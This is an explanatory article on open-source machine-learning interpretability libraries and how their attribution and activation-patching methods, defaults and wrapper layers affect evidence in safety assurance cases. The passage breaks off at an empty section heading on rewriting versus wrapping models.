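# Open-source interpretability libraries for machine learning and their use in assurance research

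## What are interpretability libraries, and what is model assurance?

An interpretability library, which some authors call an "explainability library" or "XAI library", is a reusable software package that implements methods for explaining or inspecting machine-learning models. Researchers and engineers use these packages to find out which parts of an input influenced a model's output, or what a network computes between input and output. The results can also serve as evidence in assurance, the work of justifying confidence that a system has a stated property. Anyone who uses an explanation in a safety argument has to defend both the explanation and the software that produced it, whereas a developer looking for a bug can use an explanation that is only suggestive.

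### Models and explanations

A machine-learning model is a function that turns an input, such as a heart recording or a sentence, into an output, such as a diagnosis or the next word. Its designers choose the general form of the function, and training sets the numbers in it, called parameters or weights, by adjusting them until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized language model from Meta, has about eight billion parameters. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* about AI contrasts the Linux kernel, which people wrote and whose source code other developers can read, with large language models, which acquire their behaviour in training in ways that are "often unpredictable and inexplicable".

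Anyone with a model's file can see every parameter, but a single parameter usually means nothing by itself. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows why. In a purely linear stretch of a network, one can rotate the internal representation and undo the rotation in the next matrix, which changes the stored numbers but not the outputs. Non-linear steps remove some of this freedom, and single units after such a step are more likely to have a meaning of their own, but the file still contains no readable rule such as "if the heartbeat has this shape, report this disease". According to *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021), safety engineers also lack a clear specification to check such systems against, and the learnt model is "not amenable to human scrutiny".

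An explanation is an account of why a model gave the output it did. One kind is an attribution, which scores each input feature by how much it contributed to one output. The simplest way to get these scores is to delete a word from a sentence, run the model again and record how far the probability of its original answer falls. Another kind of explanation describes the role of internal components. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, components called attention heads carry information between positions in the text, and feed-forward blocks transform it at each position. All of them add their results to a shared running total, from which the model computes its scores for the next word. Ferrando and colleagues point out that an analyst can therefore calculate how much each component contributed directly to the score of a given word. A researcher may need both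 kinds of explanation to locate the influences on an output in the text and in the network.

### From method to library

A paper describes an interpretability method mathematically. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up a model's sensitivity to each input feature along a path from a neutral reference input, called the baseline, to the real input. The formula contains an integral, which a computer can only approximate, and it leaves the baseline for the user to choose. Whoever turns the method into code has to decide how to handle both. Often that is a doctoral student who needs results for one paper and produces research code, meaning scripts that ran once, on one machine, with one model, and that nobody has promised to maintain. A library is code packaged for other people, with an installer, documentation and version numbers, and it should work on models its developers have never seen.

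*Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much research code falls short of being a usable library. The researchers searched GitHub, the main hosting site for open-source projects, for software that explains models of time series or evaluates such explanations, and found 589 distinct repositories. To remove unmaintained and incomplete projects, they dropped those with fewer than four stars (users' bookmarks) and fewer than four forks (users' copies), which left 115. Six of these met the remaining requirements, which included support for time series, an installable Python package, an associated publication and usable instructions. Some repositories were excluded because they did not support time series, so the ratio does not carry over to the whole field.

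Interpreto, a library for language models, is an example of this packaging. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) reports that the library installs with a single command and comes with tutorials, and that its developers wrote unit tests (small automatic checks) for all functions and tried it on more than 15 model architectures. The paper also lists the library's dependencies, the other packages it needs to run: PyTorch, the framework in which much of the field writes its networks, from version 2.0 upwards; transformers, a collection of language-model code, from 4.22; and NNsight, from 0.5.1. A version number identifies a release, which is a published snapshot of the code. "From 2.0 upwards" covers many releases, so two people who install the same version of Interpreto a year apart may have different versions of the packages it depends on.

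Some libraries consist largely of other libraries. Peter and colleagues found wrappers throughout their sample, meaning code that gives existing software a new interface without reimplementing it. Quantus, the most popular of their six libraries, offers 26 explanation methods, all taken from Captum, Zennit and tf-explain. XTSC-Bench builds on TSInterpret, which calls Captum for some of its methods. A fault in Captum can therefore affect people who don't know they are using it, and agreement between two libraries is weak evidence that their results are correct if both call the same code.

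### The two families

Poché and colleagues sort the open-source libraries for language models into two categories, which also suit the wider field. Attribution libraries, the older category, score inputs such as words, pixels, laboratory values or points on a curve. The best known are SHAP and LIME, each named after the method it implements, and Captum, which gathers many methods for PyTorch networks under one interface. Some methods alter the input and observe the output, so they need no access to the model's interior. Others use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, and the software must normally be able to compute through the network itself to obtain them. The user supplies a model and an input and gets back a list of scores or a coloured picture, usually within seconds for a small model.

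The other family serves mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour through its internal components and their causal roles. TransformerLens, NNsight and nnterp let a researcher stop a language model partway through its computation, read the activations (the numbers it has computed so far for this input), change them and let the model run on. These tools return raw measurements, and the researcher has to build the explanation by experiment, so more of the final claim depends on code outside the library. Packages for later steps include SAELens, which learns recurring patterns in activations, Delphi, which attaches human-readable labels to such patterns, and SAEBench, which provides benchmarks. The two families overlap. Interpreto, for example, computes attributions and also uses NNsight to analyse activations.

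### Open code and open weights

Most of this software is open source, which requires more than making the code public. *The Open Source Definition* (2006), published by the Open Source Initiative, requires a licence to let anyone redistribute the program without paying a royalty, to allow modified versions, and not to exclude any person or field of use. The source code must be in the form a programmer would prefer to modify, so deliberately obfuscated code does not qualify. Interpreto's MIT licence, for example, meets these terms. An auditor may therefore read the function that computed a score, correct it, and share the corrected version with others, including competitors of the original developers.

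None of this concerns the model under examination. Open weights are the final parameters of a trained network, released for others to run and adapt. The Open Source Initiative stresses that such a release leaves out the training code, the intermediate checkpoints and usually the training data. Its definition of open-source AI requires much more. In a trial of that definition, volunteers judged that Pythia, OLMo and T5 met it and that Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. The definition still lets developers withhold data they cannot legally share, provided that they describe it in detail. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, the security specialist Schneier calls the definition terrible because he considers the training data to be a neural network's source code. The Open Source Initiative disagrees, and argues that requiring all the data would confine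 open-source AI to a tiny niche and shut it out of fields such as medicine.

In assurance work, analysts can use either family of library on a trained model if its weights are open. If they can access the model only through a company's interface, they normally cannot get its gradients or activations, even if the library is open source. An analyst who suspects that a model has learnt a shortcut also needs the training data to check whether the examples made that shortcut possible.

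### Assurance and the assurance case

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of a system, and traces the word to accountancy. It warns that there will "never be a silver bullet". Its sample of techniques ranges from risk assessments and bias audits to formal verification, which uses mathematical proof. It doesn't list explanations as a separate technique, so they would instead provide measurements for one of the others.

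Developers and the organisations that deploy their systems can assure those systems themselves or hire an independent provider. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British assurance market. It reports that the quality of what they sell is unclear, and that providers complain that clients will not give them enough information about the systems they are meant to check. It also cites an estimate by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm, which suggests that the tools used to produce assurance evidence need checking too.

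Safety-critical engineering has long relied on the assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) adds that the argument must be auditable, so that an outsider can follow and challenge each step. *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020) notes that Britain requires assurance cases in defence, nuclear power and rail, and that two National Health Service (NHS) clinical-safety standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, require them for health software. It also observes that the argument has to be explicit because the evidence is rarely conclusive. Explanations of machine-learning models are still new to this field, and *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) finds their use in the NHS's formal assurance "limited and largely conceptual".

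The claim also determines what sort of explanation could support it. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ISO/PAS 8800, a safety standard for AI in road vehicles, which calls for an analysis of the chain of cause and effect from a triggering condition to an error. SHAP returns a ranked list of features. Even an accurate ranking does not contain this chain, so an engineer who needs it has to look for another kind of method, however well a library implements SHAP.

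### One claim and three points of failure

A medical classifier illustrates how claims, explanations and software are related in assurance. Peter and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, from electrocardiograms (ECGs). They used 3,316 recordings, half of them from healthy hearts, and the network classified 96.98% of its test recordings correctly. Cardiologists recognise the condition partly by an M-shaped deflection in the channel called V1. Suppose a hospital wants to use such a classifier, and its assurance case claims that "the classifier relies on the M-shaped pattern". The accuracy figure cannot establish this claim, because if the recordings of sick patients happened to come from a different machine, a network could score just as well by recognising the machine. The hospital's engineers therefore run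 integrated gradients from a library and offer the resulting explanation as evidence, a picture that shows high scores on the M.

That evidence can be wrong because of a bug in the code. A program that has a sign error, or assigns one channel's scores to another, can still draw a convincing picture. Integrated gradients allows one arithmetic check, since the scores should add up to the difference between the model's output for the real input and its output for the baseline. *CardioLoom* (2026) reports this check for the explanations of an ECG model. The check detects a poor approximation of the integral and some programming errors, but it would miss correct scores attached to the wrong moments of the heartbeat, because the sum would be the same.

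Correct code can still produce bad evidence if the report misstates how the method was configured. The baseline matters most, because every score is a contribution relative to it. *CardioLoom* specifies an all-zero ECG and a 128-point rule for the integral. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression detection from brain recordings, used 100 steps and computed everything twice, once from a zero baseline and once from random noise, because the explanations may depend on that choice. When researchers use a library's default settings, the report also needs the version number, since a later release may change the defaults; *Feature salience* (2026) names Captum 0.7.0. The report also needs to state how results were selected and displayed. The ECG pictures in *CardioLoom* come only from patients whom the model correctly classified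 as ill, and they show only the scores that favour the diagnosis. The paper discloses both restrictions; if a hospital omitted them from its own report, readers could mistake a filtered picture for a complete one.

Finally, the method may not describe the model even if the code is correct and the report is exact. The scores could be high on the M although the network would reach the same diagnosis with the M erased. Such an explanation has low faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computes. Software testing cannot make an explanation faithful, since the software is already doing what the formula prescribes. The survey *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) accepts that people use explanations to check whether a model has the properties they want, but cautions that explanations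 cannot guarantee that it does.

The engineers cannot tell from the picture alone which of these has happened, or whether any has. Peter and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they computed integrated gradients for their network with two libraries, one built on Captum and the other on Zennit. They used the same baseline and number of steps for both, but the pictures differed, and only the Zennit-based one highlighted the M. They do not establish why. A fault in one of the programs, or another setting that they did not match, could produce such a difference. The Zennit-based picture's resemblance to the textbook is no evidence that it describes the network correctly, because the network may have learnt to rely on something other than the pattern a cardiologist would recognise.

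## How do libraries compute which inputs mattered?

An attribution method compares a model's output for the real input with its output when a feature is missing. Most trained models cannot run with a feature missing, so the program must replace it with another value. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between methods to choices such as which value to use, and argue that users should report these choices because every method relies on assumptions. The papers that introduced LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients specify some of these choices and leave others to the programmer or the user.

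LIME and SHAP both express an explanation as a sum. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write it as

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + …

with one term for each feature. The switch zᵢ is 1 if feature i keeps its real value and 0 if it is absent, φᵢ is the feature's score, and φ₀ is the value from which the sum starts. The two methods differ in how they find the scores.

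### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) imitates the model near one input with a linear formula that a person can read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure. For a text classifier, the program does the following:

1. It assigns a switch to each word of the text, with all switches at 1.
2. It makes N altered copies, and in each copy it sets a random selection of switches to 0 and deletes those words.
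3. It runs the model on every copy and records f(z), the probability of the class that the user asked about.
4. It gives each copy a weight, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original text and σ is the kernel width.
5. It looks for the formula g with the smallest weighted error, Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))², while using no more than K words.

The coefficients of g are the explanation. For images, each switch controls a patch of similar pixels, and the program greys out a patch to remove it. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. In their example, the highest-scoring words included "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject.

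The user or programmer has to supply N, D, σ and K. The paper mentions N = 5,000 in a timing example and suggests cosine distance for text, but it recommends no value for σ, even though σ determines how much weight a copy gets at a given distance. A copy at distance 0.5 gets a weight of 0.78 if σ is 1, but only 0.02 if σ is 0.25.

The kernel's width can change the scores even when the classifier stays the same. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if two particular words are both present and 0 otherwise. There are four possible copies: one with both words, two with one word each, and one with neither. If the kernel is so wide that all four count equally, the best linear formula gives each word a score of 0.5. As the kernel narrows, the copy with neither word loses its influence, and both scores rise towards 1. A library could use a wide or a narrow kernel without having a bug.

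Random sampling adds noise, so two runs can give different scores unless the user fixes the random seed. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this noise because distant copies get little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) counts the sampling among the sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. A larger N reduces the noise, but even very stable scores can still depend on an arbitrary choice of the width σ.

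Switching parts of the input on and off also limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No set of patches can express the tone, because it is a property of the whole picture.

### SHAP

In the two-word case with the wide kernel, the fitted formula returns 0.75 for the complete text, although the classifier returns 1. Lundberg and Lee object to this sort of mismatch, and to the heuristic choice of kernel that causes it. They require that the scores and the starting value add up to the model's output (local accuracy), that a missing feature scores zero, and that a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Only one set of scores meets all these conditions. It is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games:

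φᵢ = Σ |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)!/M! · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here M is the number of features, the sum runs over every subset S of the other features, |S| is the size of the subset, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. This is equivalent to revealing the features one at a time, recording how much the output changes when feature i is revealed, and averaging that change over all possible orders. In the two-word case, a word changes nothing if it is revealed first and adds 1 if it is revealed second, so each word scores 0.5 and the scores sum to the total change of 1.

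To compute v(S), one still has to give the model values for the features outside S, which the formula does not specify. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the features in S, which is hard to calculate. They simplify the calculation with two assumptions. If the features are independent, one can fill in the missing values from background data, a sample of inputs that the user supplies, and average the model's outputs. If the model is also linear, one can replace each missing value with the feature's mean.

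The linear model f = 2x₁ + x₂ outputs 10 for the input (3, 4). For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP score is weight × (value − background mean).

- With a background mean of (0, 0), the scores are 2·(3 − 0) = 6 and 1·(4 − 0) = 4.
- With a background mean of (3, 1), the scores are 2·(3 − 3) = 0 and 1·(4 − 1) = 3.

Changing the background reverses the ranking. Both results are correct, because each compares the input with a different background. When x₁ already averages 3 in the background, this input's x₁ is typical and gets no credit for the output. Similarly, if one report used all of a hospital's patients as the background and another used only its healthy patients, the top-ranked input for the same diagnosis could differ between the two reports.

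Lundberg and Lee's paper and the SHAP library differ on the starting value φ₀. The paper's formula for linear models sets φ₀ to the model's constant term, which is 0 in this example, so the total with the second background would be 3 instead of 10. The starting value has to be the average prediction, which is 7, and the library's project page defines it that way.

For a non-linear model, replacing a background sample with its mean can change the scores. Let f = x₁·x₂ at the input (2, 3), with a background of two rows, (0, 0) and (2, 2). If the program averages the outputs over both rows, the scores for x₁ and x₂ are 1.5 and 2.5. If it first reduces the background to its mean, (1, 1), they are 2 and 3. Users who summarise a large dataset this way, as some do to save time, should say so in the report.

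The scores also depend on whether the library assumes that features are independent. Suppose a model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, but x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. For the input (4, 4) and a mean of zero, x₁ scores 4 and x₂ scores 0 if the library fills in missing features from the background data independently of the known ones. If it instead uses the expected output given the known features, knowing x₂ reveals x₁, so each feature scores 2 even though the model never uses x₂. Sarpong and Commey call the first method interventional and the second conditional. An assurance claim that a model does not use a patient's postcode, for instance, would need the interventional method, since a postcode could score highly under the conditional one just because it correlates with income.

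**From formula to program.** With 20 features there are more than a million subsets, and each may require many runs of the model. Lundberg and Lee show that a weighted linear regression, much like the one in LIME, gives the same scores if the weight of a subset with |z| features is

π(z) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |z|)·|z|·(M − |z|)]

where C(M, |z|) is the number of subsets of that size. For four features, a subset of one or three gets a weight of 1/4 and a subset of two gets 1/8. The full set and the empty set get infinite weight, which forces the total to match. This method, Kernel SHAP, has no free width parameter, but it usually works on a sample of the subsets, and the user can set the size of the sample.

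The SHAP library (version 0.54.1, October 2026) also contains faster programs for particular types of model. TreeExplainer computes exact scores for decision trees and their ensembles. LinearExplainer handles linear models and can account for correlations if the user estimates them. DeepExplainer and GradientExplainer approximate the scores for neural networks. The general command, shap.Explainer, picks a program to suit the model.

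Some explainers also reduce the background data automatically. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.52.0 added a log message for this in May 2026, but at a level that Python normally hides. A user who passes ten thousand rows may therefore need to turn on logging to learn that the library used fewer.

### Integrated gradients

A neural network allows another approach, because software can compute its gradients. The gradient at the input itself is a poor measure of contribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x would appear to have contributed nothing, although it raised the output from 0 to 1. Their solution is to collect gradients all the way from a baseline b to the input x:

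φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point b + α(x − b) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along this line, and the factor in front is the change in feature i from the baseline to the input. The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness.

For example, the function f = x₁·x₂ outputs 6 at the input (2, 3). Its gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, and with respect to x₂ it is x₁.

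| Baseline | Average gradient for x₁ | Average gradient for x₂ | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | f(x) − f(b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.5 | 1 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.5 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 5 |

From the baseline (0, 0) the two features matter equally. From (1, 1), x₂ matters more, because it has further to travel.

**Steps and integration rule.** A program replaces the integral with a sum over m points on the line. The paper uses the right-hand end of each step, at α = 1/m, 2/m, and so on up to 1. With the baseline (0, 0) and 50 steps, each score is 3.06 instead of 3, and the total of 6.12 exceeds f by 0.12. The left-hand ends would give 2.94 each. The midpoint rule, the trapezoid rule and Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which chooses its points and weights to fit smooth curves, are all exact here because the gradient grows linearly. They are generally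 not exact for real networks. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total to within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system.

The loop is short, and mistakes in it are easy to miss. A teaching notebook by Potts, for example, computes the points on the line as (b + k/m)·(x − b) instead of b + (k/m)·(x − b). The two expressions are equal when the baseline is zero, as in the notebook's example. With the baseline (1, 1), the notebook's expression would give scores of about 3 and 3 instead of 2 and 3, and the total would be 6 although the output rose by only 5.

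Checking completeness would reveal this error, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to do so every time and to add steps if the totals differ. They set no limit for the difference. *CardioLoom* kept only explanations whose total was within 15% of the change in output, a looser standard than the 5% above. Its network also contains a multiplier that rescales some gradients during training, which the researchers set to 1.0 before computing attributions. Because the multiplier does not affect predictions, testing them would not have shown whether it was set correctly.

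Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline input that conveys no signal and for which the model's score is near zero, such as a black image. Under the formula, a feature whose value equals its baseline always scores zero. With a black baseline, every black pixel therefore scores zero, even if the model relies on a dark area. One of SHAP's own examples instead uses 100 random images of handwritten digits as the background, and it finds that the blank middle of a "0" is important evidence that the digit is a zero.

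The meaning of a zero baseline also depends on how the data were prepared. It represents an average case if the developers shifted every feature to have a mean of zero, but a patient with no blood pressure if they left blood pressure in its original units. For heart recordings, *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) uses a resting ECG instead of a flat line, on the grounds that rest is the body's neutral state. Its scores describe how the recording differs from rest, whereas those in *CardioLoom* describe how it differs from no heartbeat. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* generated its noise baseline from the mean and variance of the training data, which keeps the general statistics of a brain recording but removes its structure.

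**Integrated gradients and SHAP can disagree even with the same baseline.** Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function f = min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives x₁ the whole score of 1, because x₁ is always the smaller number along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature 0.5, because the output rises only when both features have changed from their baseline values to their input values. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". An engineer who sees such a difference between two libraries should check whether they used the same method before looking for a bug.

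### Before or after the softmax

All three methods explain a single number, and a classifier produces at least two that they could explain. The network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The original papers on LIME and integrated gradients use outputs between 0 and 1, while Sarpong and Commey define the model's output as the logit.

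The choice of which output to explain changes the features' scores. Suppose a classifier has two classes, "ill" and "healthy", whose logits both start at 0. Feature A raises the logit for "ill" by 2, and feature B lowers the logit for "healthy" by 2. Integrated gradients applied to the logit for "ill" gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 0. Applied to the probability of "ill", which rises from 0.50 to 0.98, it gives each feature a score of 0.24, because the probability depends only on the difference between the logits. An engineer who sees only the logit scores might conclude that B is irrelevant, even though it affected the diagnosis as much as A did.

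Interpreto lets the user choose between logits, probabilities and log-probabilities. Poché and colleagues made logits the default because softmax makes each class's probability depend on the other classes' logits. *CardioLoom* used the logit for the disease minus the logit for its absence, which would give A and B equal credit in the example above. SHAP's demonstration of KernelExplainer uses a function that returns probabilities but sets `link="logit"`, so the scores add up on the log-odds scale. Without this option, the same code and model would produce scores on a different scale.

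### What the libraries provide

The main general-purpose libraries overlap in their methods and differ in the models they accept.

| Library | Models | Attribution methods | How users call it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Any prediction function, with faster programs for trees, linear models and neural networks | Variants of SHAP | One general command, or a specific explainer |
| Captum | PyTorch networks | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, SHAP variants, LIME, occlusion, feature ablation | The same form of call for every method |
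| Zennit | PyTorch networks | Mainly layer-wise relevance propagation; also integrated gradients | The user assigns propagation rules to layers |
| Alibi | TensorFlow and Keras networks for integrated gradients; other kinds for other methods | Integrated gradients and SHAP, besides other kinds of explanation | An "explain" command on each explainer |
| AI Explainability 360 | Depends on the method | LIME and SHAP, besides explanations by example and by contrast | A separate class for each method |
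| InterpretML | Tabular models | LIME and SHAP, besides models built to be readable | Shared commands for single cases and whole models |

Zennit specialises in layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it at each layer according to fixed rules. Sundararajan and colleagues object that this method and the related DeepLIFT can assign different scores to two networks that return identical outputs for every input, because the scores depend on how each network computes its output. AI Explainability 360, which began at IBM, and Microsoft's InterpretML also include methods other than attribution. InterpretML is best known for the explainable boosting machine, a model that is a sum of readable terms and so needs no separate program to explain it.

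Captum and Alibi have the same defaults for integrated gradients. Captum's manual page, *Integrated Gradients*, gives them as 50 steps and Gauss–Legendre quadrature, and Alibi's documentation lists the same two, with four simpler rules as alternatives to the quadrature. Comparing the libraries directly on one model is still awkward. *IntegratedGradients*, a page from Alibi's developer, Seldon, directs users to the TensorFlow version of the package, whereas Captum requires PyTorch, so someone would first have to convert the network and confirm that the conversion had not changed it.

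Some of Captum's defaults deserve more attention than the number of steps. The paper that introduced the library, *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch*, warns that users need to choose the baseline carefully. If they do not choose one, Captum uses zeros. The completeness check is off unless the user requests it with the option return_convergence_delta. Another option, multiply_by_inputs, controls whether Captum multiplies the average gradient by the distance from the baseline. Without this step, the worked example with the baseline (1, 1) gives 2 and 1.5 instead of 2 and 3, and x₁ becomes the more important feature.

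A common interface makes it easy to try several methods on one model, but it can also hide how much they differ. In Captum, changing one name in the code switches from integrated gradients to occlusion, which covers parts of the input and measures the effect. Both methods return scores in the same shape and produce the same kind of picture, but the scores measure different things and need not add up to the same total.

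### Libraries that call other libraries

Peter and colleagues counted how many methods each of their six time-series libraries implements itself and how many it wraps or reuses.

| Library | Own methods | Methods from other libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Quantus | 0 | 26 |
| XTSC-Bench | 0 | 16 |
| TSInterpret | 6 | 10 |
| SIGN-XAI-2 | 2 | 9 |
| tsCaptum | 0 | 5 |
| time_interpret | 18 | 0 |

Of the 92 entries, 66 come from other libraries, and three of the six libraries contain no attribution method of their own. The totals count some methods more than once because several libraries offer the same ones.

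A request to XTSC-Bench for integrated gradients passes through TSInterpret and Captum to PyTorch, but the user's script mentions only XTSC-Bench. At each of these layers, a programmer may have set a default, changed the data format or renamed an option. In a wrapper by the OpenXAI Project, the user can set the baseline and the number of steps, and the wrapper forwards any other options to the underlying library. If the user omits one of those other options, the library's default applies, and the wrapper's manual may not mention that default.

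Some wrappers also alter the calculation. tsCaptum divides a time series into chunks before it calls Captum, which saves computing time. Each chunk then gets a single score, so a narrow peak gets the same score as the moments around it. The explanation also depends on the chunk size, which the original methods don't specify.

An update to the inner library can change results or break the wrapper. SHAP 0.45.0, released in March 2024, changed the format of its scores for models with several outputs from a list to a single array. The first element used to hold the scores for the first class but now holds those for the first case, so a wrapper that still picks element 0 may return plausible numbers with a different meaning. Old machines may also be unable to install an update. Captum 0.8.0 dropped support for Python 3.8, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, so a computer that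 still runs that version has to use an earlier Captum, whichever wrapper is installed.

The name of a method therefore does not reliably identify the code that runs. Peter and colleagues obtained conflicting ECG pictures from methods that were both called "integrated gradients". To identify the program that produced a score, an engineer has to trace the calls to the library that does the arithmetic and record the versions of both that library and the wrapper.

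## How do libraries give access to the inside of a language model?

Attribution scores can show that a language model relied on the word "Eiffel" when it answered "Paris", but not where in the network it linked the two. To find out, researchers read and change the activations while the model runs. Some libraries do this on a rewritten copy of the model, and others attach to the model's original code. The choice affects which models a researcher can study and how reliably the results apply to the model people use.

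### Layers, attention and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that researchers often use for tests, each vector has 768 numbers and passes through 12 layers. A layer consists of an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its result to the vector x that it receives:

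x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

Ferrando and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. Each token has one, which starts as the token's own vector.

Attention heads carry information between tokens. Each head gives a weight to the current token and every earlier one, with the weights adding up to 1, and mixes information from those tokens in those proportions. If a head gives "Tower" a weight of 0.9 when processing the last token of "The Eiffel Tower is in", most of what it adds to that token's residual stream comes from "Tower". After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final token's vector into one logit for each token in the vocabulary.

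A researcher can identify an activation by its component, layer and token position, for example the output of the attention block in layer 5 at the token "Tower".

### Hooks and caches

A hook is a function that a programmer attaches to one point in the network. PyTorch calls the function whenever the computation reaches that point and passes it the activation. The function can read the activation, store a copy for later (caching), or return different numbers for the rest of the network to use.

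*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) shows such a replacement in Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt is "The truth is the", and the hook sets three neurons in the feed-forward block of layer 16 to 10 at the last token. The model then produces "lie" rather than "truth". In plain PyTorch, the intervention takes six lines of code to define the function, attach it, prepare the input, run the model and remove the hook. If the programmer forgets to remove the hook, it also sets the three neurons to 10 in every later run. In NNsight, the same intervention takes three lines and applies only to a single run.

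The TransformerLens command `run_with_cache` runs the model once and returns its logits and a dictionary of activations. The keys are names such as `blocks.0.hook_in`, which refers to the residual stream as it enters the first layer. Storing every activation can take a lot of memory, because each attention head has a weight for every pair of positions. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 144 million attention weights. Researchers who work with long texts or larger models usually have to choose in advance what to store.

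### Activation patching

Reading an activation shows what information is present at that point in the model, but the model may not use it. Activation patching tests whether the model uses it by replacing the activation with one from a different input and observing how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for the technique.

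*PatchLens* (2026) illustrates activation patching with two prompts. "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". A researcher runs the model on both prompts and caches the activations from the first run. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, using a hook to replace one activation with its counterpart from the Eiffel run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry some of the difference between the two prompts.

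To measure the shift, researchers often use the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose this score is 3 in the Eiffel run (the clean run), −1 in the Colosseum run (the corrupted run) and 1 in the patched run. The fraction of the effect that the component restores is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 2/4 = 0.5

A fraction of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the full clean score. The fractions of different components need not add up to 1. For example, if the information stays in the residual stream from layer 3 to layer 6, patching it at any one of those layers could restore nearly the full score.

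The two prompts should differ only in the fact under study, and their tokens should line up. "Eiffel Tower" and "Colosseum" may split into different numbers of tokens, so the fifth token in one prompt might play a different role from the fifth in the other. A short tutorial, *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines*, changes only a surname, from Hart to Carroll. It caches activations from the Carroll run and uses them to overwrite the residual stream at the surname's position, between layers 6 and 7 of the Hart run.

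The patching in this tutorial runs in the opposite direction from the patching in the Eiffel example. Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run is called denoising, and copying a corrupted activation into a clean run is called noising. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same component. Suppose two heads both carry the name of the city and the model needs only one of them. In denoising, restoring either head brings back the full score, so both seem decisive. In noising, corrupting either head has no effect because the other still works, so both seem irrelevant. If the model needs both heads, the results are reversed. A library will run either experiment correctly, so a report has to state the direction as well as the fraction.

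Some experiments replace the activation with zeros, random noise or an average over many inputs, so they do not need a matching second prompt. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros and noise can put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use, so its reaction may reveal little about its normal behaviour. They also describe self-repair, in which later components compensate for a change and make the patched component look less important than it is.

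Patching every component at every position requires one run of the model for each combination. A faster approximation uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection between components from two forward passes and one backward pass. According to Ferrando and colleagues, researchers have found two situations where such estimates miss components that matter, so an analyst should confirm important results with real patches.

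### Rewriting the model or wrapping it

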